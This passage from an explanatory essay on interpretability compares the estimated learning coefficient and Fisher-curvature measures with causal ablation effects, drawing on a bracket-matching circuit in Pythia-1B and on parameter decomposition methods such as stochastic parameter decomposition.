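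If γ is negligible and the loss along a direction is w², the average of nβw² is 1/2 for any nβ, because raising nβ shrinks the average of w² by the same factor. If the loss is w⁴, the average of nβw⁴ is 1/4. An unused direction doesn't affect the loss, so it contributes 0.

In practice γ isn't negligible. A direction with curvature μ then contributes

½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

so the estimator counts a direction fully only if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ). The table shows the contributions for γ = 100.

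| Curvature μ | nβ = 10,000 | nβ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A contribution of 0.25 can therefore come from a loss that rises as the fourth power or from a parabola whose curvature is at the threshold. Raising nβ distinguishes them, because the parabola's contribution moves towards 0.5.

Researchers usually produce the draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches and adds random noise to each step. This adds more settings, such as the step size and the number of early steps to discard. The estimate can also be negative if the trained weights aren't at a minimum, since the draws may then have a lower loss than the trained weights.

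### Training stages and attention heads in small models

According to Cullen and colleagues, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) compared the coefficient with the abilities of small language models during training. Changes in its curve corresponded to new linguistic abilities, and the curve helped show when certain circuits began to form. Ji and colleagues report that a version of the estimator that varies only one component's weights has distinguished the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms researchers already knew.

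Cullen and colleagues studied grokking on modular addition, using networks with one hidden layer and the activation function z². A hidden unit with d incoming and p outgoing weights typically contributes (d + p − 1)/2 to λ. The 1 is subtracted because the unit can be rescaled without changing the function the network computes. For addition modulo 97, with d = 194 and p = 97, this is 145 per unit, up to a limit set by the number of distinct functions the network can compute. They describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high coefficient to a generalising one with a lower coefficient. In their experiments, the estimated coefficient tracked the start of generalisation.

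Wang and Murfet used such measurements to change what a model learned. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they studied the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. They measured how the freedom of each component's weights responded to small changes in the training data, and found which tokens were most closely linked to the circuit. Counting these tokens more heavily in training made the circuit form earlier, and counting them less heavily delayed or prevented its formation.

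An intervention on the training data is better evidence than two curves that change at the same time. But more training on repeated sequences would probably make a circuit for repeated sequences form sooner anyway, so the result doesn't show that the geometry was needed to find the right tokens.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Comparing flatness with a mechanism in a larger model requires identifying the mechanism without using flatness. Ji and colleagues did this in Pythia-1B. Each of the model's 16 layers has eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints from its training.

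The task was to complete nested strings of four bracket types, such as "( [ ] { } )". A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. A simple algorithm solves this by keeping a stack, an ordered list of the open brackets, so the researchers knew the correct value of every intermediate quantity. Pythia-1B was only moderately good at the task. At the end of training, its top prediction was the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first at 86% of positions.

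Ji and colleagues removed components one at a time, restored them step by step until most of the performance returned, and used patching and other standard tools to work out their roles. They assigned 26 components to five stages:

1. The first layer's eight heads and its MLP encode the bracket.
2. The MLPs of the next five layers and three early heads update the stack.
3. Five later heads read which type of bracket has to close next.
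4. One MLP converts this type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs shape the final prediction.

To test the second stage, they took the outputs of the components that write the stack and removed the 24 directions that carry it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of 24 directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

They then measured the flatness around each component's weights while holding all other weights fixed. Their loss was the KL divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the model with changed weights. A checkpoint is always at a minimum of this loss, even if training hasn't finished, and the Hessian there is the Fisher information.

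They kept the draws inside a region where the predictions hardly changed. A draw counted as inside only if the divergence was at most 0.02, the ordinary loss changed by at most 0.1 and accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The same limits applied at half and a quarter of the distance. When each weight moved by about 2.5% of the typical weight in its table, all 256 draws were inside the region for 99.96% of the component–checkpoint pairs. When each weight moved by about 20%, all the draws were inside for only 52% of the pairs.

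Within the region, the loss was very nearly quadratic. For the 2.5% moves, it differed from the Fisher approximation by a median of 0.04%. The estimated learning coefficient therefore measured almost nothing except curvature. At nβ/γ = 10,000, factors other than curvature accounted for about 0.03% of the estimate.

The estimate also did not settle at one value, because it counts the directions whose curvature is above γ/(nβ), and Pythia's curvatures are spread out with no gap between used and unused directions. The count grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in nβ/γ between 10,000 and 1,000,000. A published coefficient for a model like this therefore means little without the settings used to estimate it.

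### Changes in curvature and causal effect

The simplest summary of a component's curvature is its Fisher trace, which is half the sum of its curvatures. It gives the average rise in the loss after a small random change to the weights. Ji and colleagues compared this trace with the component's causal effect, measured as the KL divergence after setting the component's output to zero.

For each component, they ranked the changes in both quantities between consecutive checkpoints and correlated them, correcting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation over the 144 components was 0.51, and 97% of the correlations were positive. A smaller group of components had a correlation of 0.55 on both the original strings and a new set. The median correlation between the values themselves, rather than their changes, was only 0.15 after the same correction.

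Most of the 0.51 is not specific to the component. The value was 0.56 for components in the circuit and 0.49 for the others, so being in the circuit made little difference. Ji and colleagues also replaced each component's causal effect with the median effect of all components at that checkpoint, and with the effect of another random component.

| Measure of flatness | Own effect | Median effect | Another component's effect |
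|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Curvature when the output is rescaled | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The Fisher trace predicts the typical component's effect almost as well as the component's own trace does. The traces of different components also followed similar paths, falling by a median factor of 9.4 and then rising again late in training.

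One reason is that a component's Fisher trace depends on the whole network. Earlier layers determine its input, and later layers determine how strongly its output affects the prediction. Ji and colleagues separated these influences by building hybrid models with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from another. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the changes in its trace. Later in training, changes in those weights alone would have lowered the trace, but changes in the component's input raised it.

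The count of constrained directions is the learning coefficient, λ, estimated at a high nβ/γ. It was specific to its component, but it worked much better outside the circuit (0.47) than inside it (0.09). A small example from the same paper helps explain the difference. If an output has mean sθ and variance 1, with θ = 1 after training, then λ is 1/2 for any positive s, but the effect of setting θ to 0 is s²/2, so doubling s quadruples the effect without changing λ. The effects of the circuit's components apparently grew in the same way, along directions that the data had already constrained.

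The third measure is the curvature of the loss when the component's output is multiplied by 1 + g, for small g. It matched the causal effect almost perfectly and was specific to the component. But setting g to −1 ablates the component, so this mainly shows that slightly changing a component's strength and removing it completely gave similar results over training. This is useful for someone worried about saturation, but it provides little information about flatness in the weights.

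As expected, redundancy made Fisher traces a poor guide to the effect of removing components together. The eight heads in the first layer compensate for one another, so removing all of them did far more damage than the sum of the separate effects. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with that sum, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together. A measure of how pairs of components interact did somewhat better than chance. Its median correlation with the extra effect of removing both components was between 0.14 and 0.16 for circuit pairs on three new batches, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

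These results come from one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the estimated coefficient ranked the 144 components similarly to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues hadn't identified a circuit.

### What the standard sampler measured

Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD on every component with settings like those in earlier work. Sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Stronger localisation kept the predictions the same, but the samples then reflected little except the localisation.

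Draws this far away measure how the loss departs from the parabola. The per-component SGLD estimates had a median correlation of 0.50 with the loss's fourth-order term, and about zero with the Fisher trace and with the curvature under rescaling. The sampler also hadn't settled, since in about 90% of the runs on single components, the average loss was higher in the second half of the retained draws than in the first.

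The SGLD estimate seemed to follow something the model was learning. During training, the distance to the most recent open bracket became readable from the model's activations, and the estimate's correlation with this readability was 0.71, or 0.59 after adjusting for time. But the correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.05, which suggests two slow trends more than two simultaneous events.

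This is a reason to repeat the experiments on training stages in small models while recording how far the draws move and how much the predictions change. It doesn't refute the findings, because the same settings may keep the draws closer in small models.

### Weights that matter only on some inputs

A direction can be steep over the whole dataset and still be flat on most examples. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and on each example only one of x₁ and x₂ is non-zero. Both weights matter over the whole dataset, so λ is 1. But w₂ has no effect on the output for examples where x₂ is 0, and w₁ has no effect for the rest. This pattern suggests that the network contains two separate mechanisms.

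Parameter decomposition looks for such patterns. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes Apollo Research's first version, which splits the weights into parts that add up to the original weights. It trains these parts so that each is simple and only a few are needed on any input. For every input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters, keeps the k highest-scoring parts and runs the network with only those. It then adjusts the parts so that the output matches the original network's.

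The test network compresses five inputs into two hidden numbers and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Few inputs are non-zero at a time, and each column of W matters only when its own input is non-zero, so the correct decomposition has five parts with one column each. A standard factorisation of W, such as singular value decomposition, could find at most two parts.

The method recovered the directions of the columns almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but the recovered columns were about 11% too short. With 40 inputs and ten hidden numbers, the similarity was 0.996 and the columns were 6.5% too short. The smaller test was fragile and worked only after a change to how the method computed the scores.

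Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, split up gradients instead of the weights themselves. For each input, they measure the distance between the network's output on that input and its output on another randomly chosen input, and compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights. They then look for a set of weight directions such that the gradient for any pair of inputs can be rebuilt from only a few of them.

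On the same kind of network with five inputs, the method found five directions, each nearly parallel to the weights for one input. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the matching output. The method rebuilt the gradients with a 19% error, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several inputs are non-zero at once. However, the method starts from gradients at the trained weights, so it would miss a mechanism that is saturated there.

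### Replacing gradient scores with ablation

Braun and colleagues acknowledged that saturation could also make their own gradient scores unreliable. They thought this might be one reason the method was so sensitive to its settings, and suggested integrated gradients or learned masks as remedies.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the gradient scores and removed the need to choose k in advance. A small trained function predicts a number g between 0 and 1 for each part on each input. The method multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and trains the resulting network to reproduce the original output. A penalty pushes every g towards 0, so g should stay high only for parts the network needs on that input.

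Scaling inputs by random amounts can reveal some redundancy. If we multiply both inputs to part C of the six-input function by random numbers between 0 and 1, the output falls whenever the two numbers add up to less than 1, which happens half the time. But with ten such inputs, any one of which would be enough, the random numbers would add up to less than 1 only once in about 3.6 million draws. Training would then almost never include a case showing that at least one input has to stay on.

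*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses this problem in a later version of the method. It adds adversarial ablations, which search for harmful combinations instead of relying on chance to find them. It also adds a penalty that favours simpler computations, and applies the method to a language model trained on natural text.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out another problem, which arises with sequences. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows. A function that takes only one token's activation as input may have to give both occurrences the same g, so the paper makes the scores depend on position. It also cautions that ablations are "not truly causal", because the removed part interacts with the rest of the model.

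### Whether flatness identifies a mechanism

Flat directions can rule out explanations. If changing a combination of weights leaves every output the same on the data, an explanation of those outputs can't depend on the value of that combination. In the earlier example where two units always have the same activation, an explanation can refer to u + v, but the outputs provide no basis for assigning u and v separate roles.

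The same measurements of flatness can be consistent with quite different mechanisms. Ji and colleagues construct a family of models in which two components change the logits by ax + by + κabz, where a and b are the changes in the components' strengths, x, y and z are +1 or −1 depending on the output token, and κ is a constant. If κ is 0, the components act independently. Otherwise, the effect of one depends on the other. All these models have the same Fisher information and a learning coefficient of 1. But the effect of removing both components equals the sum of the separate effects when κ is 0, and exceeds it by 2.3 when κ is 3.

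The coefficient is more useful for choosing between mechanisms that are already known. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge bracket strings, using data on which two algorithms are equally successful. One checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other only checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets, so it would accept ")(". In Bayesian theory, if two solutions have the same loss, the odds favour the one with the lower coefficient by about n to the power of the difference, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, that is 100 to 1. Wang and Murfet chose training examples to raise one algorithm's coefficient relative to the other's, and the share of networks that learned each algorithm shifted as intended. They note that it is still a hypothesis that ordinary training follows these odds. They also had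 to know both algorithms before they could compare the coefficients.

I therefore think flatness limits where a mechanism can be but doesn't identify it. Parameter decomposition comes closest to identifying mechanisms, because knowing which inputs need a part is a strong clue to what the part does. But it also relies heavily on the assumptions that mechanisms are simple and that few are active at a time, and the newer versions use ablation. In Pythia-1B, the curvatures could show that an early MLP's weights were constrained, but it took probes and interventions to find out that the MLP was updating a stack.
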